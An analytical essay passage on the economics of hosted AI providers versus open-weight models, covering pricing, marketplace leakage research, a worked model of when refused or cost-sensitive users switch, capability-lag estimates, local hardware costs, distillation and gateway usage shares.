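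A flat fee works almost as well if the creator can change it. In the example, a fee of 1 was too low when ν was 0.005. If the creator raised it to 2, consumers would demand quality 52, which costs about 13.5 to make, and the ten fees would bring in 20. For every level of ν, some flat fee keeps the creator in business, because the only requirement here is that α times ν stay between 0.0066 and 9.49. This extension of the example is not in the paper, which assumes that the creator cannot set the fee. In the paper's model, the creator goes out of business because the fee stays the same while technology improves.

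AI providers do set their own prices, and they charge in two main ways. One is a subscription, which looks like the flat fee. Gupta examined public pricing pages in September 2026 and found that 16 of the 29 AI companies' products with visible prices were subscriptions with a usage quota, while another 23 had no public price. Unlike a flat fee alone, the quota stops a heavy user from getting unlimited computing for a fixed sum.

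Providers can also give subscribers on higher tiers more access to better models. Anthropic charges $100 a month for its Max plan, which lets subscribers use half of their weekly limit on Fable, its most capable family of generally available models. According to Anthropic's price list, subscribers to the smaller Pro plan have to buy extra credits to use Fable at all.

The other way is to charge by the token, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their APIs. The bill then grows with the amount of text, which is only loosely related to quality. Length and quality rise together when a model "reasons" in writing before it answers. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses a service where longer reasoning can make the answer more accurate but also raises the user's bill and makes them wait longer. The paper's experiments with two small open-weight models on mathematics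 and science questions support this link between longer reasoning and accuracy.

But a bill can also grow without any gain in quality. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that providers have a financial incentive to overstate the number of tokens, and that users cannot check the count. Prices can also fall as quality rises. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, although the newer model scores higher on every test the page uses to compare them.

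In the original model, a per-token price is what suppliers charge for production, since Ali and colleagues use the number of tokens as an example of g(w). A provider that charges this way is selling computation at a markup, and its customers can compare the price directly with the cost of doing the same computation themselves. In the example with serving costs, the creator spends 6ν·g(w) on ten people, or 0.6ν·g(w) each, while a consumer at home would spend 1.5ν·g(w). Any price between those two amounts covers the creator's costs and keeps its customers. Both amounts shrink together when ν falls, so cheaper production alone does not drive the provider out. Its survival depends on how much more cheaply it can produce than its customers can.

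### From content creators to AI gatekeepers

In Ali and colleagues' example, AI companies are the suppliers. This section instead treats a hosted provider as the middleman, and Ali and colleagues do not draw the conclusions below.

Training a model is an AI company's closest equivalent to the creator's one-off production, since the company does it once for all its customers. In the original formal model, consumers who leave must pay the production cost themselves, whereas people who download an open-weight model don't pay for its training. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) treats training as the developer's sunk cost and counts only computing, rented or owned, as the user's cost of an open model.

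Free weights remove the advantage that protected the creator. In the example with serving costs, a consumer who gets production free pays only 0.5ν·g(w) to run the result, less than the provider's 0.6ν·g(w). The provider then cannot survive at any price, whether it charges a flat fee or per token, and this is true for any cost function and any number of customers. If users can get the same quality free and run it as cheaply as the provider, they will pay the provider no more than the running cost, so it cannot recover the cost of training.

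Real providers can avoid being driven out by offering something better than the best free model or by running models more cheaply than their users can. With many customers, even a small cost advantage is enough. With 1,000 customers, the provider's cost in the example falls to 0.501ν·g(w), barely above the user's 0.5ν·g(w). A busy provider has an obvious advantage because most individuals would leave expensive hardware idle for much of the day.

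Large organisations may not have this handicap. The one described in *Thomson* (2026) runs GLM-5.2 itself and reports saving 19.7% compared with what third-party hosts charge for the same open-weight model. Its in-house system had handled over 40 million requests since April 2026, so its machines were presumably busy. The figure doesn't include a comparison with closed models, which might do better work.

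The free supply also depends on developers continuing to give models away. Jamison and Yu estimate, from Hugging Face data, that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs to the developer. They infer that developers expect to gain later, for instance by learning from what others build on their models. Developers who stopped expecting those later gains might keep their next model private. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would fall behind as hosted models improved.

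The consumers in the original model are identical, so either all of them leave or none do, but actual users do not behave like this. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one API. They found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of comparable intelligence, but no single model dominated across different uses. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, also concludes that even drastic differences in cost do not fully shift demand. Most of this evidence concerns switching between hosted models, where leaving is easy, so behaviour is likely to be even less uniform when people have to set up a model at home.

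Users also have different reasons to leave, which a single threshold for everybody hides. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Some members resented safety filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Members also complained that open models were generally less capable than proprietary ones.

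*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models the AI market more closely. In it, businesses that differ in how productively they can use AI choose between a closed model with an API price and a free open one. Demand for the closed model rises with its lead in quality and falls with its price, so the provider loses customers gradually as its lead shrinks. Like the original model, however, the paper does not account for refusals.

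Suppose the provider in the creator's example serves nine customers normally and refuses the tenth, who wants help with a fraud, so that the quality on offer for that request is zero. When ν is 1, the other customers get quality 1.25 from the provider and have no reason to leave. The fraudster can make content of quality 0.5 alone, with a surplus of 0.25, and does so because it is better than nothing. The provider still earns a healthy profit. Production costs are already low enough for the fraudster to do without the provider, even though they would have to fall much further to threaten its business.

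In this example, the refusal still reduces the fraudster's payoff from 1.25 to 0.5. The difference shrinks as production gets cheaper and disappears when ν reaches 0.25. If all ten customers pay, the provider's profit peaks at that same point, when its refusals no longer have any effect.

The model measures total welfare as the sum of the gains to suppliers, the middleman and consumers, so it includes a fraudster's gain but not the victims' losses. This omission matters little in a study of artists and their audiences. But when the middleman is an AI provider, removing it can leave other people worse off even if consumers are not.

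## Why some users leave and most stay

In Ali and colleagues' formal model, a middleman keeps all its customers or loses all of them. In Hagiu and Wright's *Marketplace Leakage*, only some buyers leave, to buy directly from a seller they found on the marketplace. The seller avoids the marketplace's fee and can offer a lower price, but the buyer faces some inconvenience, called a switching cost.

### Why a marketplace tolerates leakage

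Li and Lin (2026), in *Marketplace or Reseller?*, work through this mechanism for a marketplace with a single seller. Let f be the marketplace's fee per sale and d the discount the seller offers for buying directly. A buyer leaves if the discount is larger than their switching cost. If switching costs range evenly from zero to a maximum μ (mu), a share d/μ of buyers leaves. The seller gains f − d on each of them, because it saves the fee and gives up the discount. It therefore chooses the discount that maximises

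(f − d) · d/μ

The answer is half the fee, d = f/2. The share of buyers who leave is then f/(2μ), and the marketplace earns f(1 − f/(2μ)) per buyer.

Suppose the highest switching cost is $40, and the seller makes $80 on each sale before paying the fee.

| Fee | Discount for buying directly | Share of buyers who leave | Marketplace's income per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 25% | $15 |
| $40 | $20 | 50% | $20 |
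| $60 | $30 | 75% | $15 |
| $80 | $40 | 100% | $0 |

The marketplace earns the most with a $40 fee, even though half its buyers then leave. Halving the fee would keep half of the buyers who would have left, but it would bring in less money. Everyone leaves only when the fee reaches twice the highest switching cost, and a marketplace has no reason to charge that much. Leakage still reduces its earnings, since it could charge the full $80 if nobody could leave.

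A platform can even gain when buyers and sellers who trade repeatedly bypass it. *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions* (Enache and Rhodes, 2025) models buyers who need the platform to find a seller, and so make their first purchase there, but can make the second privately. If all buyers want to buy twice but some value the platform's conveniences more than others, the platform collects one fee from those who care little about the conveniences and two from those who care a lot. It earns more this way than if everybody had to stay. If buyers differ only in how often they want to buy, private purchases cost the platform money instead.

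### What a platform can do about it

*Marketplace Leakage* compares six remedies. A marketplace can offer benefits that buyers lose by leaving, such as insurance, help with disputes, or escrow, in which the marketplace holds the payment until the seller delivers. It can limit communication, which makes private deals harder to arrange. Airbnb, for example, lets guests book some homes without talking to the host first, and a study cited by Enache and Rhodes found that this reduced bypass by 9%. A marketplace can also charge a referral fee for the introduction, or forbid sellers to charge less elsewhere (a price-parity clause). The other two remedies are to bring in competing sellers and to hide sellers who lure away too many buyers.

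The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the platforms it covers from using price-parity clauses. Christmann and Rösch's *Platforms, information asymmetry and leakage* (2025) also cites a European Court of Justice ruling against Booking.com's clauses.

Most of these remedies depend on the platform having introduced the buyer to the seller. An AI provider does not introduce its users to open-weight models, so it has no introduction to charge for and no conversation to restrict. It also cannot set a minimum price for a free download. It can still offer benefits, such as a better model or one that already works with the customer's other software, but these are of little use to someone whose requests it refuses.

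Li and Lin study a more drastic response, in which the platform buys the product and resells it, so that buyers never learn of the supplier's direct channel. But as leaving gets easier for buyers, the supplier can demand a higher wholesale price, and eventually the platform resells less. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is to host open-weight models behind its own filters. That could win back customers who left to save money, but not those who left to escape the filters.

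### Evidence from other platforms

Leakage is hard to measure because the deals are made outside the platform. Xie and Zhu found a way to detect it on China's largest on-demand cargo delivery app, which matches customers with van and truck drivers. They looked for cancelled jobs where the driver still passed the pick-up and drop-off points at about the right time and the customer completed no similar trip through the app. In 2019 the app gradually introduced a 15% commission in 33 cities. Leakage among drivers who paid it rose from 3.92% to 7.87% of jobs. It did not visibly change among drivers who paid a monthly membership fee and were exempt. Drivers chose whether to become members, so the groups were not identical, but a separate estimate of what would have happened without the commission also gave a rise of about 3.2 percentage points.

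More than nine in ten jobs therefore stayed on the app despite the commission. Xie and Zhu estimate that going private typically cost a driver and customer a combined ¥20 to ¥25 ($3 to $4) in hassle and lost services, while the average commission was ¥16.5. Drivers and customers went private more often on expensive jobs, where there was more commission to save. Drivers passed on about half of the saving to their customers, as the seller does in Li and Lin's example.

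Two-thirds of the drivers in a sample of 1,971 did at least one job privately within 137 days. Since most jobs stayed on the app, many of these drivers must have kept using it, so a platform can lose part of a user's business while keeping the user.

Leakage rates vary widely, even among cleaning platforms. Enache and Rhodes cite an estimate that a European cleaning platform would host 24% more cleanings if nobody bypassed it. In *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2022) used location data to check whether cleaners were returning to clients' homes for private work. They concluded that at most one in 83 relationships formed on the app would end in bypass. Given this range, it would be unwise to apply a leakage rate from any of these businesses to AI.

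The studies are more useful for showing why people leave. One factor is trust, since a private deal with a stranger is risky. The American Marketing Association's *Platform Exploitation* (2021) describes contractors who meet customers through an app and then arrange later jobs privately, even where the rules clearly forbid it. Gu and Zhu's *Trust and Disintermediation* (2021) tested the effect of trust in a randomised trial on a freelance marketplace. The trial's registry entry, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018), says it ran for less than four weeks in early 2015 and included more than 10,000 people. The marketplace displayed freelancers' past satisfaction scores, and clients became more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But Enache and Rhodes report that these freelancers worked 13% fewer hours on the platform, which suggests that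 they were arranging work privately. When trust was high enough, the revenue lost to these private deals offset the revenue gained from better hiring.

Convenient tools for leaving matter too. China blocked Skype without warning in October 2017, and freelancers there lost their main way of talking to American clients outside the marketplace that had matched them. *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2024) estimates that the block reduced bypass of the marketplace by around 18%. According to an earlier draft, Gu compared these freelancers with similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and used an algorithm to score chat messages for signs that people intended to deal privately. This measure would miss anyone who left without mentioning it on the platform. The effect was larger for experienced users than for new ones, and larger for personal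 clients than for businesses. Gu attributes this to sensitivity to cost.

In *Platform Leakage and Disintermediation Prevention* (2023), Chintagunta, Huang and colleagues hired contractors to pose as buyers on a service platform and propose private deals to sellers. They randomly varied how much commission a deal would avoid and whether the platform could monitor the conversation. A later account of the experiment, *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation* (2023), reports that 51.7% of sellers were willing to deal privately. More than 40% agreed even when the platform could monitor the messages, and moving to an unmonitored channel raised the figure by up to 21.3 percentage points. A larger saving made no significant difference on average, because it attracted some sellers and put off others.

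These sellers already had a willing buyer, so the 51.7% does not mean that half of all trade moves off the platform. It does suggest that many people who stay on a platform would leave if someone made it easy. The result on monitoring is also relevant to AI, because providers cannot monitor the use of downloaded models at all.

Leaving an AI provider is in one way more attractive than leaving a delivery marketplace, because an AI user decides alone and keeps all the benefit, while a driver has to persuade a customer to pay directly and then share the saving. But an AI user who gives up a leading hosted model will often have to use a weaker one, while a customer who pays the driver in cash gets the same delivery.

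### A leaving rule for AI users

None of these works contains a rule for AI users, but their reasoning suggests one. A user leaves a hosted provider when

price saving + value lost to refusals > capability given up + switching cost

The value lost to refusals is what the blocked requests would have been worth to the user. The capability given up is the value the user loses by moving to a less capable model. The burden of switching includes money, time, skill and inconvenience, and a user who expects to benefit for a year can spread it over twelve months.

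In an example with invented amounts, a copywriter and a fraudster would each get $1,000 of value a month from a hosted model that refused nothing. Switching to an open-weight model would save each of them $30 on price, but they would each lose $100 of capability and bear $50 in switching costs. Real prices and capability gaps depend on the task.

The copywriter loses 0.5% of the value, or $5, because the provider's filter occasionally blocks a harmless request. Switching to an open-weight model would bring the copywriter $35 but cost $150, so the copywriter stays. The fraudster loses 80% of the value, or $800, to refusals, and leaves because switching brings $830 for the same $150.

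The fraudster cares much less about price than about refusals, and would leave even if the alternative cost almost $650 a month more than the hosted model. The copywriter would stay unless the saving grew from $30 to more than $145. With the other amounts fixed, a user leaves once refusals remove more than 12% of the value, because at 12% the $120 in lost value plus the $30 saving equals the $150 cost of leaving.

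Now suppose the provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 9,900 are like the copywriter and 100 are like the fraudster. It loses 1% of its customers, which would barely affect its revenue, but that 1% includes everyone the filter was meant to stop. The total loss is small because few customers want what the provider refuses, but those few have the most to gain by leaving. The provider would also find fewer fraudsters to ban, even if those who left were committing as much fraud as before.

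The provider might not lose even that 1%, because the fraudster, like the cargo drivers, can move some of the work and leave the rest. Suppose the alternative delivers 90% of the hosted model's value on every task. Using it only for the refused requests gives the fraudster $720, well above the $50 switching cost. Moving the remaining $200 of permitted work, such as translation or bookkeeping, would save $6 in price but lose $20 in capability, if both change in proportion to the work moved. The fraudster therefore keeps the hosted account for permitted work and commits the fraud elsewhere, so a count of customers would show no leakage.

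More people leave as the alternatives improve. If the capability given up fell from $100 to $50 and the switching cost from $50 to $20, users would leave once refusals cost them more than 4% of the value. Those users could include security researchers and crime novelists. The copywriter would still stay, since leaving would bring $35 and cost $70. People the provider never refused would leave only if the two costs together fell below $30.

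### Misusers who stay and lawful users who leave

The fraudster in the example knows what to do after a refusal, but many people who misuse AI may not. Some are unskilled and have never heard of open-weight models. Others act on impulse and might lose interest before a model finished downloading. For them, the switching cost can be far above $50. If finding and setting up an alternative cost the fraudster $900 in a month instead of $50, leaving would cost $1,000 in total and bring in only $830, so the fraudster would stay with the provider.

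Whether a user leaves also depends on how long they plan to keep misusing a model. A setup that costs $600 in equipment and time comes to $50 a month for someone who runs scams all year. Someone who wants help with a single $300 scam would spend more on the setup than the scam would bring in, and will not bother. A refusal may therefore stop occasional offenders while professionals switch to an open-weight model. Occasional offenders could still try to trick the hosted model, but that gives the provider more chances to notice them.

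Research on marketplaces supports the idea that knowledge affects who leaves. In their theoretical model, Christmann and Rösch distinguish customers who know which service they need from those who rely on the platform to tell them, and argue that bypass varies with the mix of the two. In a later version of their paper on the cargo app, Xie and Zhu find that letting people negotiate their own prices increased bypass only when both driver and customer had bypassed the app before. If AI users learn the same way, a misuser who has set up an alternative once will find it easier to use again.

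Provider safeguards also depend on leaving being difficult if they are to stop unskilled misusers. An unfiltered host such as Venice.ai removes most of the technical work, since the user needs only an account and a means of payment. A fraudster who wouldn't spend $900 on a local setup might still leave for a website that takes ten minutes to join. Because misusers can choose the easiest route, the skill needed to run a model at home is a poor guide to how many will stay.

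None of these marketplace studies measured how many misusers are determined and how many are impulsive. The people who left were avoiding fees, and nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt anybody. The rule implies that misusers who stay will tend to be less skilled, less committed or less often refused than those who leave, but not that every misuser will leave.

Lawful users leave too, sometimes for reasons the rule omits. A law firm might value keeping its files off other companies' servers at $200 a month. If its other amounts match the copywriter's, leaving brings it $235 and costs $150, so it leaves even though the filter rarely affects it. If the filter keeps mistaking a security team's legitimate work for an attack, the team might lose 15% of the value to refusals. Leaving would then bring it $180, which also exceeds the $150 cost. Hugging Face had both reasons for switching to GLM-5.2.

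Lawful users can make up most of those who leave a hosted provider, even if each is unlikely to go, because there are so many of them. Suppose a provider has 100 fraudsters and 9,900 lawful customers. Sixty of the fraudsters leave, and the other 40 stay because they lack the skill or patience to switch. Among the lawful customers, 3%, or 297 people, leave for privacy or because of mistaken refusals. A fraudster is then 20 times as likely to leave as a lawful customer, but only about one leaver in six is a fraudster. The choice to run a model at home is therefore weak evidence that someone means harm.

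## How good and how cheap the downloadable alternative is

A user who leaves a hosted provider usually gives up some capability and may save some money. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models, whose weights are private, on one general index, though other measurements show longer lags. The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so people who run a model at home often have to use one that is only as capable as older leading models.

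### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model of equal ability. Researchers measure ability on a common scale, usually an average over many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

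By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, so a model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. On their release days, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

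All these figures give the age of the closed models that open ones can now match, but not how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index in December, and the length of its lead will be known only when an open-weight model reaches that score.

### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method counts a near-tie as catching up, because the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the scores Epoch recalculated from random samples of the test results. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six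 months.

Epoch AI also measured the gap as 8 points on its general index. It found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress at the average rate. This conversion is rough because progress comes in jumps, but it suggests that four months is a low estimate.

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the method. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble those in a public benchmark, and the benchmark's own questions sometimes end up in the training data. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for.

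Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai compared it with. Training for the public test may not explain all of the wider gap on the private one, because the private test may separate strong models better.

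Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

Benchmarks may still understate what a user loses in everyday work by choosing an open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work.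 They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around Fable, which do not come with a downloaded model.

### The lag in cyber ability

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that models attack without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and a model can stall because of poor planning as well as poor hacking.

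In October, Epoch's cyber index showed open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones. The best open-weight model was then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's estimate differs from AISI's partly because of timing, since GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when AISI published, while GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months when Epoch did. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own, a dangerous skill that the closed Claude Mythos Preview had shown about five months earlier.

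| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, private tests only | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 months |
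| Mantell and Stewart, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | About 3 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's 2026 figure is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for cyber through most of 2025. Epoch's general average rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues argue that catching up takes half as long with each new generation of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasoned at length before answering, but only 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent. Their trend is based on three generations, and they chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. They also find that the gap widens when a closed developer makes a breakthrough and narrows as others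 copy it, so a trend depends heavily on where in this cycle it starts.

### Hosted prices

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures don't account for failed attempts, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

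These are the prices customers pay Z.ai or DeepSeek to run the model on the company's servers, not the cost of running it locally.

Closed models aren't always more expensive than open-weight ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares models' scores and costs on a set of nine evaluations by Artificial Analysis. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, at $0.68 and $0.84 per task. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task, but xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84, the same cost as Kimi K3. Open-weight models can also get more expensive as they improve. GLM-5.2 cost $0.44 per task and scored 7 points lower than GLM-5.3.

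Comparing prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others for the same task. On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5 used 57,000 and completed more of the tasks.

### What local running takes

The first obstacle to running a large model at home is memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory, and each weight takes up a certain number of bits. Developers often use 8 or 16 bits per weight. Repackagers can shrink this to about 4, usually with some loss of quality. Four bits are half a byte, so a model with 320 billion weights, or parameters, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, needs

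320 billion × 0.5 bytes = 160 GB

for its weights alone. The text the model is working on takes up more. A high-end consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so the weights would completely fill five of them. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would need about 377 GB. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, which is the same size, at 8 bits per weight on data-centre processors.

Speed is the next problem. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, 40 billion, for any one token. This reduces computation but not the memory required, because the next token may use different parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer must read 20 GB of weights from memory per token. A machine that reads 400 GB a second can therefore write at most 20 tokens a second for a single user, and its processor is idle for much of that time, waiting for data.

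A shared server uses its hardware more efficiently by processing many requests together. It reads each group of weights once and applies it to several users' text before reading the next. In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests use different weights, so a server needs heavy traffic to get the full benefit, which a popular host has.

A private machine also costs its owner money while it sits idle. In this example, which uses invented amounts and leaves out electricity, a private machine costs $10,000 and generates 20 tokens a second. A shared server costs $300,000 and generates 20 tokens a second for each of 100 users. Both last three years.

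| Machine | Hours of use per day | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | $127 |
| Private | 24 | $5.29 |
| Shared | 12 | $3.17 |
| Shared | 24 | $1.59 |

The server costs 30 times as much as the private machine but produces 100 times as much text, so it is cheaper per token even when it is idle half the time. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 writes. Using the private machine for an hour a day would cost almost 29 times as much per token, and running it around the clock would still cost slightly more than Z.ai charges.

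Someone who already owns a suitable computer only has to pay for electricity. The Reddit member who processed 8 billion tokens for $20 counted only that expense. A company with steady work can also keep its machines busy enough to save money, as the organisation in *Thomson* did. Others can rent a powerful machine by the hour, which avoids paying for idle time but makes them dependent on a cloud company.

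The fraudster in the earlier example would have paid almost $650 a month more than the hosted price to avoid refusals. A $10,000 machine costs about $278 a month over three years, so the fraudster could afford one if they had the money up front and expected to stay in business that long.

### Models that fit a home computer

Smaller models avoid most of this expense. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

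In February 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a model with 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up 17.5 GB and fit easily on a 32 GB graphics card. Epoch gave the model 144.9 points on its general index, level with Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that score in April 2025, so the small model was about ten months behind the best closed models.

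Epoch's margin of error for this score runs from 141 to 151, which spans many months of progress. Epoch also tested Alibaba's hosted version, and a copy shrunk to fit a home computer might do somewhat worse. Even so, the small model scored only about 3 points below Kimi K2.5, a far larger open-weight model from the month before, and about 12 points below Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, a home user lost much more capability by giving up the best closed model than by choosing a small open-weight model over a large one.

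### Why the lag stays short

Closed developers find it harder to keep their ideas private than their weights. Cloutier and colleagues describe how competitors identify what made a new model better, work out how its developer did it and repeat it in their own models. Some of the research is public anyway. By mid-2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, every major AI company was publishing work on the methods behind such models. Closed developers also shorten the measured lag of open models by holding finished models back. The lag is usually counted from a closed model's release, which leaves out the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

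The makers of open-weight models are also good at their work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results, since the company's line of models goes back to 2021. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on simulated work tasks instead of training a new model from scratch. It used AI agents to build many of the simulations because its own developers could not make enough.

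A more disputed explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a hosted provider can keep them secret and still supply a competitor with training material. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

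On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models. Distillation could weaken US limits on selling advanced chips to China, because learning from a competitor's model can make up for some of a developer's lack of computing power.

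The review is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but it doesn't show how much of the progress comes from it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers borrow from Chinese companies in a different way, by building products on Chinese open-weight models.

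The short lag does not show whether Chinese developers keep up mainly through distillation or through their own skill. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait until the stronger model is available, so its lag would be short but never quite disappear. Copying published ideas would produce the same pattern. Distillation requires access to hosted providers' models, so if it is the main reason the lag is short, providers could lengthen the lag by finding and closing the accounts that collect their models' answers. Closing those accounts would gain them little time if the Chinese developers' own skill matters more.

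## Whether hosted services are losing their users

The largest AI companies are still growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the 800 million its chief executive had announced in October 2025. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

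Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. But Fortune reported that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests it was struggling with the cost of serving customers rather than with finding them.

Totals like these can hide a shift to open-weight models. If demand for AI grows quickly enough, a provider can lose part of its customers' work every month and still report record revenue.

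### Open-weight use on the gateways

The best public evidence on whether users are moving to open-weight models comes from gateways, services like OpenRouter that pass requests on to many companies' models. *State of AI*, which covers 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open-weight models processed about a third of tokens by late 2025 and concluded that their share had settled at roughly 30%. By June 2026 it had risen to 69.1%, according to the investor Tunguz.

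Vercel's customers started moving to open-weight models later but did so even faster. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) put the open-weight share of tokens at 29% in June, up from 11% in April. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reported 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported over 70% by October.

| Gateway | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
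|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About 33% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Not reported |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

Spending moved much less than tokens. In August, open-weight models had 56% of Vercel's tokens and 14% of the spending, while closed models had 44% of the tokens and 86% of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much on average:

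(86/44) ÷ (14/56) ≈ 7.8

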